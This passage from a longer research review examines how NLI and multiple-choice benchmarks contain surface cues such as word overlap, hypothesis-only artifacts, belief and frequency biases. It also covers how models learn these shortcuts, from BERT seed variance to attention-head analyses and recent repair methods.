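The classifier did well because the workers shared a few writing habits. For a true hypothesis, they often replaced a specific word in the premise with a vaguer one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". For a possible one, they added a detail or a motive, using words such as "tall" and "because". For a false one, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the premise were sleeping. The instructions may have encouraged this, since SNLI's example of a true hypothesis for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors".

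Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The largest gains were on SNLI (69% accuracy) and MNLI (about 55%), where people wrote the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. On one dataset that a program built from older annotations, their classifier scored 86.6%, while the best published model that also saw the premise scored 80.6%.

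A correct answer without the premise can come from general knowledge rather than a quirk of wording. For example, one hypothesis in these collections is that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, which a reader can judge true without the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept such knowledge as part of understanding language but doubt that using it is in the spirit of the task.

The size of the cue also depends on the classifier used to measure it. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone. They report 71.9% on SNLI, about five points more than the simple classifier, and 90.1% on MNLI, 36 points more. For the MNLI result, a flaw in the experiment seems more likely than a cue that other researchers missed.

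A low score can also mislead. *SEA-NLI* reports that two 27-billion-parameter chat models had an F1 of 21% to 29% when given only the hypothesis, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that the data are free of simple cues. But a sensible model given no premise will mostly answer "neutral", and with three equally common labels, always answering "neutral" gives an average F1 of 17%. The low scores therefore mainly show that the models responded to the missing premise. Finding cues specific to a dataset requires training a classifier on it, as Gururangan and colleagues did.

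### Hypotheses from language models

Researchers increasingly ask language models to write test data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received, and collected about 134,000 training pairs from each model. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 86% to 96% on these collections, compared with 72% on SNLI.

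The models repeat phrases more than people do. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs over 10,000 times in GPT-4's training data, mostly to contradict a premise about some other activity, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" just as often. A classifier restricted to ten words scored above 60% on each of the three collections, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

Some of the cues in human-written hypotheses also appear in GPT-4's. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses correctly labelled 88% of GPT-4's, a higher share than of SNLI's own. Bad labels do not explain the GPT-4 results, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of its labels in a sample of 300 pairs, compared with 93% of SNLI's. However, they analysed unfiltered output, and many published datasets are filtered or reviewed by people first.

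### Options without the question

The equivalent test for multiple-choice questions hides the question and shows only the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, did this with 12 models and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on the ARC school science questions, most of which have four options.

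They also compared answering immediately with reasoning first. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 model-benchmark combinations when the question was visible, and in 15 of 36 when it was hidden. Longer reasoning helped only slightly when the question was hidden.

Some successes did come from a superficial cue. One question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the right answer.

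More often, the models wrote that they were recalling facts, eliminating absurd options, or guessing the missing question and answering it. When they guessed the question and answered correctly, the guess matched the real question in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When they answered incorrectly, the guess matched in only 9% of cases on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

What a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence. A model may also have seen the questions in training, although none of the guesses reproduced a question word for word. Even so, a high options-only score does not prove that a benchmark rewards trivial tricks. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking benchmarks, tries to separate such tricks from inferring the question by asking the model to guess the question along with the answer and checking whether the guess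 was close.

### A cue in the data and a cue in the model

A partial-input test measures what a model can do with only part of the input, so it does not show what the model does with the full input. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), success on such a test shows "that a cue exists, not that models use it".

Gururangan and colleagues split each test into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. DIIN, the strongest of the three full models they tested, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. A model that used only the classifier's cues would have scored 100% and 0%, so DIIN must have used other information too. The 21-point gap suggests that it also used the cues, but part of the gap could arise without them. For example, contradictions that contain "nobody" may be easier to recognise even for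 a model that uses both sentences.

A better test changes the premise and leaves the cue in place. For example, the hypothesis "The dogs are sleeping" contradicts the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", and the word "sleeping" is a cue for contradiction. If the premise becomes "Two dogs are snoring on a rug", the hypothesis is entailed, but a model that relies on the cue will still answer "contradiction".

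*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) made edits of this kind to items that a partial-input model had labelled correctly. It found that models trained on the full pairs did use the premise and could override strong cues in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied the idea to more tasks and datasets, but concluded that full models may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and data.

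The test can also miss a cue that a model does use. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this by planting code words in SNLI, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis, so that only the combination gives away the label. A scheme of this type could look like this:

| | Hypothesis has code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has code A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
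| **Code B** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |
| **Code C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |

Each code on its own occurs equally often with all three labels, so a classifier that sees only one sentence can only guess. A model that sees both sentences can work out every label from the two codes without understanding either sentence. Lexical overlap is a naturally occurring cue of this kind, because measuring it requires both sentences. A dataset can therefore pass a hypothesis-only test even though a model can still score well on it by using the overlap heuristic that HANS exposes.

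### Mirrored items: Balanced COPA

Researchers can make cues inside the options useless instead of looking for them. COPA has 1,000 items, each with a premise and two alternatives, and the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports that RoBERTa, trained on the alternatives without the premises, chose correctly 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Common words partly explain this result. In 21% of the training items, the word "a" occurred in only one alternative, and that alternative was right 57.5% of the time.

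The researchers then had five fluent English speakers write a second premise for each of the 500 training items, so that the wrong alternative became the right one:

| Premise | "I bleached the shirt" | "I patched the shirt" |
|---|---|---|
| "The stain came out of the shirt" | right | wrong |
| "The shirt did not have a hole anymore" | wrong | right |

Each alternative is now right once and wrong once, so no word in it can predict the answer. The new items were only slightly harder for people, who solved 97% of a sample of 100 and 100% of the originals.

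The table shows accuracy on COPA's original 500 test items after training on each version. The easy items are the 190 that the alternatives-only model answered correctly in all three training runs.

| Model and training data | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original COPA | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT, Balanced COPA | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, original COPA | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
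| RoBERTa, Balanced COPA | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

BERT lost nine points on the easy items, which is good evidence that it had been using the cues. Its gain on the hard items is within the variation between training runs. Its overall accuracy stayed well above chance, so it had also learned something else. RoBERTa's gap between easy and hard items shrank from six points to none after balancing, so it probably relied on the cues a little, although the paper concludes that it does not appear to rely on them.

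Balancing does not remove shortcuts based on word association. "Hole" goes with "patched" and "stain" with "bleached", so a model can solve both versions without working out what caused what. Kavumba and colleagues tested this on the original COPA by scrambling the words of the alternatives and leaving the premise intact. RoBERTa still averaged 78%. This result shows that COPA rarely requires a model to work out who did what, but it does not rule out understanding, because a scrambled sentence keeps much of its meaning.

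The look-alikes in the ionic-liquids lists lack even this balance, because each is false whatever the claim.

### Answering from belief

Besides matching a cue or inferring the hypothesis from the premise, a model can reach a right answer in at least one other way. It can interpret both sentences correctly but ignore the premise, answering "entailed" because it already treats the hypothesis as true. This tendency is called attestation bias.

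The table compares the word matcher with two other hypothetical programs on four items. The believer answers "entailed" when the hypothesis is true in the real world, and the reasoner answers "entailed" when the hypothesis follows from the premise.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Word matcher | Believer | Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google bought YouTube | Google owns YouTube | entailed | entailed | entailed |
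| Google owns YouTube | Google bought YouTube | entailed | entailed | not entailed |
| Lions are fed on hay | Lions eat hay | entailed | not entailed | entailed |
| Apple owns Samsung | Apple bought Samsung | entailed | not entailed | not entailed |

The believer is right on the first and last items and wrong on the other two. It would also pass most paraphrase tests, because a person who thinks lions don't eat hay will also reject "Lions feed on dried grass". Stable answers under paraphrase are therefore evidence against word matching but not against reliance on belief.

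McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, measured the bias in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. Their items come from the Levy/Holt set, in which premise and hypothesis name the same two things and differ in the relation between them. They chose pairs in which the inference holds in one direction only, and worked in three steps:

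1. They asked the model whether the hypothesis, on its own, was true, false or unknown. A hypothesis that the model called true counted as attested.
2. They replaced the relation in the premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which no longer entails that Bush is a politician from Texas. Almost every "entailed" answer is now an error.
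3. They compared how often the model made this error for attested and for other hypotheses.

They also scored the models on the original pairs, separating items where the model's belief agreed with the correct label from items where it conflicted. On their scale, a random classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

| Model | Error rate for attested hypotheses, relative to others | Score when belief agrees with the label | Score when belief conflicts |
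|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 1.9 times | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2 times | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 2.0 times | 79.1 | 31.5 |

The researchers checked the random premises and found that 9.6% still entailed the hypothesis. This may account for a small part of the ratios, but the gap between the last two columns is too large to explain this way.

Names seem to trigger the recall. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice". When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in such pairs with labels like "location X", GPT-3.5 went from recognising 92.3% of the true entailments to 75.7%. It recognised 66.5% with real but rarely mentioned names and 55.3% with very common ones. The swaps don't change how the two sentences relate, so word matching cannot explain these losses. McKenna and colleagues suggest that the more a model's training data covers something, the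 worse the model does on new inferences about it.

### Answering from word frequency

In the same study, McKenna and colleagues describe a second bias, relative-frequency bias, which does not depend on what the model believes about the hypothesis. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and entailment usually runs from the specific to the general. For example, "she sprinted" entails "she ran", but not the reverse. A model could therefore guess the direction of an entailment by answering "entailed" whenever the hypothesis uses a more common expression than the premise.

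Because they could not search the models' training text, they estimated frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books from 1950 to 2019, and dropped the third of the pairs whose frequencies were most similar. They again used random premises, this time replacing names with labels such as "location X" so that the models had no facts to recall. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM wrongly answered "entailed" 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as often, respectively, when the hypothesis was the more frequent expression as when it was the rarer one.

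Word frequency is a surface cue because a program can count it without knowing what any word means. Many of the controls in earlier experiments would not remove it. Two sentences with any degree of overlap can differ in how common their verbs are, and a paraphrase that replaces a common verb with a rare one changes this cue even if the overlap stays the same.

Frequency affected scores less than belief did. With the original names, the three models scored about 10 points lower on items where frequency pointed to the wrong answer, and 48 to 74 points lower where belief did. With names removed, the frequency losses grew to 13 to 20 points. The models apparently fall back on frequency when they have no relevant facts.

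### Using belief to support inference

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed a remedy that exploits attestation bias instead of suppressing it. If the premise is true and the inference holds, the hypothesis must also be true, so a model that only reports whether the hypothesis is true gives the right answer.

In rough outline, to decide whether "Lions are fed on hay" entails "Lions eat hay", the model first labels the types of thing involved, here an animal and a food. It then writes about ten premises of the same form that it judges to be true, such as "Cows are fed on grass" and "Pandas are fed on bamboo". It decides whether each premise entails the matching hypothesis, such as "Cows eat grass", and the method averages these answers to get its answer to the original question.

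The table gives scores on 1,784 Levy/Holt items on the same scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and method | All items | Belief agrees with the label | Belief conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct question | 23.9 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5, generated examples | 35.5 | 56.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, direct question | 36.7 | 81.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, generated examples | 50.9 | 69.6 | 23.8 |

The method helps overall, but scores remain low where belief conflicts with the label, and both models do worse where belief used to give the right answer. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is limited because a hypothesis can be true in every example without following from the premise. Most animals that are fed on grass live on farms, but "Cows are fed on grass" does not entail "Cows live on farms". The method also made the frequency bias worse, because the models chose well-known names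 for their examples.

### Belief and validity in syllogisms

The pairs in McKenna and colleagues' study depend on what verbs mean. A syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, depends only on its form, so it separates belief from inference more cleanly. Psychologists have long known that people accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, first released in December 2025, tested 14 models for this effect on four kinds of item:

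| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk. |
| **Invalid** | All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects. |

Poddar and colleagues started from 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each, for 160 items in total. One version used nonsense words such as "blargs", one reversed the order of the premises, and one did both. They measured belief bias as accuracy on items where validity and believability agree minus accuracy on items where they conflict. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive gap, and the average was 10.8 points.

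The measure is flawed because it counts conclusions with nonsense words as unbelievable. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 items where validity and belief agree are invalid, and that 58 of the 78 items where they conflict are valid. A program that always answers "does not follow" would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points, even though its answers don't depend on whether the conclusion is believable.

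The last column below shows the gap that each model's general bias towards one answer would produce if believability had no effect, calculated from the model's published precision and recall.

| Model | Valid items accepted | Invalid items accepted | Reported gap | Gap from leaning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.1% | 0% | +0.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.6% | 0% | +7.9 | +4 |
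| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 9% | +12.5 | +2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.1% | 54% | −13.7 | −25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 9% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 42.8% | 0% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.2% | 2% | +46.9 | +43 |

Across all 14 models, leaning accounts for about 7 of the 10.8 points. Llama 3.2 3B, which has the largest gap, rejects nearly everything, and the Qwen model's gap disappears. Belief affects Gemma by about 11 points, although Gemma had seemed to show the opposite of a belief bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows an effect of similar size.

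A more balanced set of items avoids the problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a shared test of 960 syllogisms balanced over the four kinds. A program that always answers "does not follow" gets half of the agreeing items and half of the conflicting items right on such a set, so its gap is zero.

Poddar and colleagues also conclude that strong models are good at logic but struggle to judge plausibility, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6% on validity and 51.7% on believability. But the researchers never asked the models about believability and instead graded the answers to the validity question a second time against it. A model that answered every validity question correctly would score 51% by that measure.

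The strongest models judged these items by their logical form. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to all four versions of a syllogism 99% of the time, whether it was about calculators or made-up things called "blargs". The weaker models' results reflect a mixture of belief, bias towards one answer and error.

### Everyday and textbook inference

Going by form is the right policy when the question is whether an argument is logically valid. Textual entailment asks what a typical reader would infer, and the two questions sometimes have different answers. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested which one models follow. They built 200 items from ten patterns of inference, including these:

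| Premise | Conclusion | Accepted in everyday reasoning | Valid in standard logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining. If it rains, the ground is wet. | The ground is wet. | yes | yes |
| 2 + 2 does not equal 5. | If 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. | no | yes |
| You are obliged to tell the truth. | You are obliged to tell the truth or lie. | no | yes |
| You may have cake or fruit. | You may have cake. | yes | no |
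| It might be raining. | It might not be raining. | yes | no |
| It must be raining or snowing. | It must be raining. | no | no |

The conclusion about the blue car follows in standard logic because "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, a rule called vacuous truth. In the standard logic of permission, being allowed "cake or fruit" does not imply being allowed cake, because the premise is true even if only fruit is allowed.

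Four of the models reason at length before answering, and three do not. Both kinds did well where everyday reasoning and logic agree, at least when the non-reasoning models were told to think step by step. Where everyday reasoning and logic differ, the reasoning models mostly followed logic. On vacuous truth, they agreed with everyday judgement close to 0% of the time, and the non-reasoning models often agreed with it more.

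To measure the preference, Ozeki and colleagues took the items on which the two standards disagree and calculated:

formalist bias = (share of answers that follow logic) − (share that follow everyday judgement)

It was much easier to prompt models to be more formal than less formal. A model that always follows logic scores 1, and one that always follows everyday judgement scores −1. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, most models scored close to 1. When it asked what people would naturally infer, no model scored below about −0.65, and the two open-weight OpenAI models in the study stayed near 0.

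Neither word matching nor belief can explain the answers on vacuous truth, because the conclusion about the blue car shares few words with its premise and a model has no reason to believe that the car is there. In one written solution to a vacuous-truth item, a Qwen reasoning model translated the sentences into symbols, rewrote "if A, then B" as "not A, or B" and concluded that the statement must be true because A is false. The model did reason from the premise, but textual entailment uses a different standard, so an entailment test would mark the answer as an error.

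The set also includes a control for word overlap. People infer "It might be raining" from "It might be raining or snowing", but they do not infer "It must be raining" from "It must be raining or snowing". Each premise contains every word of its conclusion, so a model that only matched words would accept both inferences. The reasoning models mostly rejected the second, which suggests that they take account of what "must" means.

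The everyday labels come from discussions in logic and linguistics, and Ozeki and colleagues have not yet compared them with answers from a large group of people. Some labels are open to dispute. For example, the inference from "You may take the train" to "You are free not to take it" is labelled acceptable in the set, but a careful reader might reject it. A model that rejects it may be overly formal, or may just be cautious about what the speaker meant.

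## How training creates the cue, and where it sits in the model

BERT seems to have the grammatical knowledge that HANS requires, so much of its failure probably comes from the sentence pairs it learned the task from.

### Why the heuristic costs so little

During training, a program adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training pairs. A shortcut that rarely causes an error gives the program little to correct. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs in which each HANS heuristic gives the right or the wrong label:

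| Heuristic | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The first row includes the pairs in the second, and the second includes those in the third.

MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, so a model that always followed the lexical overlap rule would lose only 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. If it learned an exception for the 133 pairs with a dropped negation, it would lose 0.03 points, which is the most it could then gain by learning that word order matters in lexical-overlap pairs.

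The strict rule applies to fewer than 1% of the pairs, so it cannot explain how BERT reached 84% on MNLI. BERT more likely learned a graded version, in which more shared words make "entailed" more probable. This would fit the results of Rajaee and colleagues, whose BERT model wrongly labeled most non-entailed pairs as entailed at full overlap but very few at low overlap.

The imbalance may come from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that a worker who needs a true statement can save effort by reusing the premise's words. Few workers would think to write a false statement from exactly the same words.

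### One hundred copies of BERT

The training data barely determine whether a model learns the heuristic or the grammar, so small random differences in training can decide it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the random order of the training pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

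| Test items | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, non-entailed, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, non-entailed, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, non-entailed, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| Subject and object swapped (part of the lexical overlap items) | 0 | 19 | 66 |

The BERT model in the original HANS experiment got 0% on the swapped items, but another BERT model trained the same way got two thirds of them right.

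Later work sorted the 100 copies by their accuracy on the lexical overlap items. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the better copies and the failing ones lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of weight settings with low training error. A model cannot move gradually from one basin to the other without making more errors. Once a copy has settled in one, further training on the same data is unlikely to move it out.

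These results show that a difference in score between two models may not come from their designs. Scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap items had a standard deviation of 12 points across copies of the same model, so the difference between two randomly chosen copies has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two copies would differ by 17 points or more about a third of the time. A 17-point gap between single copies of two different models is therefore little evidence that one design is better.

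Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are also single copies, since each company released one set of weights. Sarkar and Saha's scores are valid for those weights, but researchers would need several Gemmas trained in the same way to attribute a difference in scores to Gemma as a type of model. Scores could vary less among those Gemmas than among the BERTs, because chat models learn from far more varied data. They could also vary more, because McCoy and colleagues started every BERT from the same pretrained weights and expect more variation if pretraining is repeated too.

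### Repair with a few hundred counterexamples

Min and colleagues reasoned that if BERT already has the grammatical information and only fails to use it for entailment, training on a few examples of one construction should correct the failure and also help with other constructions.

They took hypotheses from MNLI and swapped subject and object. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became a premise, and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" became its non-entailed hypothesis. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained 15 copies of BERT on each version. Accuracy on HANS's swapped items was 53% with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405, which is about 0.1% of the training data. The table shows accuracy on non-entailed items, in percent, with the largest set:

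| Items | Example | MNLI only | With 1,215 added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 19 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" → "The doctors saw the manager" | 41 | 89 |
| Clause after a verb | "The managers heard the secretary resigned" → "The managers heard the secretary" | 2 | 50 |
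| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers" | 1 | 13 |
| All lexical overlap items | | 28 | 73 |

The added pairs contained only swaps, so the gains on prepositional phrases and on clauses after a verb are good evidence that BERT already had the grammatical information. Passives are the exception, and Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may not represent them well. But it can learn them from direct examples, since it did well on them after training on the 30,000 HANS-like pairs of the 2019 experiment. In another condition, Min and colleagues added pairs with scrambled words and random labels, which did not help. BERT therefore needs to see how word order matters, not just that shared words are unreliable.

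The repair left accuracy on MNLI at 84%. It lowered accuracy on the entailed lexical overlap items in HANS, because the model became less likely to predict entailment when overlap was high. Average accuracy on the whole of HANS still rose from 57% to 65%.

Counterexamples can also teach a new shortcut. In the 2019 experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some kinds of item out of the added pairs to see whether BERT could still handle them. When they left out the entailed passives but kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

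The effect on accuracy for ordinary pairs also depends on the model. With all 30,000 added pairs, BERT's MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The accuracy of the Decomposable Attention model, which ignores word order, fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. Because this model cannot distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor", it can fit such pairs only by giving less weight to word overlap on all examples.

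### Interventions from 2025 and 2026

Min and colleagues knew which heuristic they wanted to remove. *UNMASK* (August 2026) describes a procedure that first has to find the cues:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads MNLI pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair.
2. **Filter.** A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label, and a second test on held-out pairs confirms them. Ten patterns survived, including three versions of lexical overlap and a negation in the hypothesis.
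3. **Verify.** GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same, and a second model checks the result. If the trained classifier then gives the associated label a clearly lower probability, it was using the pattern.
4. **Retrain.** The researchers train the classifier again with a method that gives it less credit for pairs that the patterns alone can solve.

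The third step tests whether a model uses a cue found in the data, which a partial-input test cannot show. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplies the odds of its label by ten in MNLI. In a manual check, 94 of 100 rewritten pairs had kept their label. But the rewriting often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect of any one pattern may be too large.

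*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) adds a graph of each sentence's meaning to the model's input, alongside the two sentences. Adding the graphs during training lowered BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52% to between 47% and 49%. GPT-4o, which received the graphs in its prompt without further training, improved on HANS but did much worse on MNLI.

The researchers found that GPT-4o's answers followed the similarity between the premise and hypothesis graphs more closely than the correct labels did. The model had in effect acquired a new overlap heuristic, rejecting a hypothesis if its graph differed from the premise's. This works on HANS, where swapping the doctor and the lawyer changes the graph. But sentences with the same meaning can have different graphs if they use different words, and MNLI has many such pairs.

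Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, put advice about the task into the training objective. They illustrate the problem with a made-up function of two numbers. Every training example fits both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second", so the data cannot tell a model which rule to learn, much as MNLI barely distinguishes overlap from entailment. Their method trains on each example three times, once as it stands, once after a sentence of good advice and once after a sentence of misleading advice:

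loss = L(plain) + λ × [L(good advice) − γ × L(misleading advice)]

L is the model's error in predicting the correct answer. The minus sign penalises the model for reaching that answer under the misleading advice, and λ and γ set the strength of the two extra terms. The model gets no advice at test time. When the training advice was to use the first number, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the made-up function rose from 65.3% to 96.3%. For HANS, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on a small part of MNLI.

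The table compares the gains on HANS with the costs, as accuracy in percent before and after.

| Intervention and model | HANS | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| *UNMASK*, BERT | all items: 52.4 → 65.0 | MNLI: loss of at most 1.2 points |
| Meaning graphs, GPT-4o | all items: 82 → 87 | MNLI: 91 → 75 |
| Advice in training, Llama-3.1-8B | non-entailed: 39.2 → 47.5 | HANS entailed: 99.9 → 98.7; MNLI: 92.0 → 91.5 |
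| Advice in training, Qwen2.5-7B | non-entailed: 45.1 → 50.3 | HANS entailed: 99.2 → 99.0; MNLI: 92.8 → 92.9 |

In this table, only Gao and colleagues' figures separate entailed from non-entailed HANS items. With *UNMASK*, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed items must have risen by about 23 points or more, because an ordinarily trained BERT already accepts about 98% of the entailed items and has almost no room to improve on them. RoBERTa gained less, from 74.5% to 78.6% on all items, but it started much higher.

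The advice method requires the fewest resources, but its gains are the least certain. Gao and colleagues do not report how much their HANS figures vary between seeds, and gains of 5 and 8 points are small compared with the spread among the 100 BERTs. The results before the repair may matter more. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models in the ionic-liquids experiment, scored 92% on MNLI after ordinary training but still accepted 61% of the false hypotheses in HANS. A newer and much larger model can therefore also have a strong preference for overlap after training on MNLI.

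Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, instead train a model to give the same answer whatever the wording of the prompt. Their method treats the majority answer across several prompt wordings as correct and trains the model towards it, without human labels. Agreement between wordings rose by an average of 11.6% over 11 datasets and mean F1 by 8.9%. But this might not remove a heuristic. If a model accepts "The doctor left early" under most wordings of the prompt, the majority answer is wrong and the training would reinforce it.

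### Attention heads that match words

Researchers have also looked for the heuristic inside the trained model. A model like BERT has layers, each with several attention heads. For each word, a head determines which other words in the input the model draws information from.

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, trained BERT on MNLI and then searched for smaller sets of heads that could do the work of the whole model. They switched off the other heads by replacing their output with its average, so that it no longer depended on the sentence. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds at each of two sizes:

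| Share of the model switched off | MNLI | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | within 3 points of the full model | varied widely, for example from 4.1% to 50.2% on one kind of item with "if" |
| 70% | 74% to 76% | almost no correct answers |

One half-size version of the model did better on swapped subjects and objects, and another did better on "if", so seeds matter even within a single trained model.

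Bhaskar and colleagues found nine heads that were present in every version of BERT they examined, including those that failed HANS completely. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that BERT contains separate sets of heads for the heuristic and for grammar that compete during training, because such sets should have few heads in common. Four of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both premise and hypothesis. All nine were already present at the last point in training before the model began to improve on HANS. As it improved, more heads were needed to reproduce its HANS results, while the number needed for MNLI stayed about the same.

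Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns a core of simple features and later adds heads that build on them. This fits the counts from MNLI, where word matching reduces errors on many pairs and so is learned early, while the rare exceptions affect the model only later.

Removing the core from the full model made its HANS results much worse. Any model has to match "doctor" in the hypothesis with "doctor" in the premise before it can check what the doctor did. A head that matches words is therefore not itself a heuristic, and the model goes wrong only when it answers from the match alone. *UNMASK* found something similar for cues in general. One of the methods it compares erases the verified cues from BERT's internal representation, which lowered its MNLI score by about 15 points.

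### Amplifying heads in Gemma 3

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, strengthened attention heads instead of removing them. They studied sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", in which "who" is the object of "liked" although it comes earlier. They found the heads that make this connection by activation patching: they ran a model on this sentence and on a near copy with "that" instead of "who", copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the prediction of the next word changed. A few heads in the early and middle layers had most of the effect, and these heads were largely the same across seven constructions.

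Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of such heads in Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, by a constant and tested it on HANS:

| Output multiplied by | 0.8 | 1.0 (unchanged) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS accuracy | 51.6% | 52.3% | 53.5% | 54.9% |

Accuracy at the strongest setting is 3.3 points higher than at the weakest and 2.6 points higher than in the unchanged model. The steady rise suggests a real effect, but even the best result is close to the 50% that a model would get by giving every item the same answer.

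The same technique could test Sarkar and Saha's claim that Gemma-2-9B relies on similar sentence structure more than on meaning. An experiment could run as follows:

1. Write each wrong option in two wordings with the same meaning, one close to the claim in structure and one not. Do the same for each right option.
2. Use activation patching between the two wordings to find the heads in Gemma that respond to the similarity.
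3. Weaken those heads. If Sarkar and Saha are right, Gemma should accept fewer of the similar wrong options and should not lose the reworded right ones.
4. Weaken the same number of randomly chosen heads as a control, and repeat the experiment in Llama and Mistral, where the effect should be smaller.

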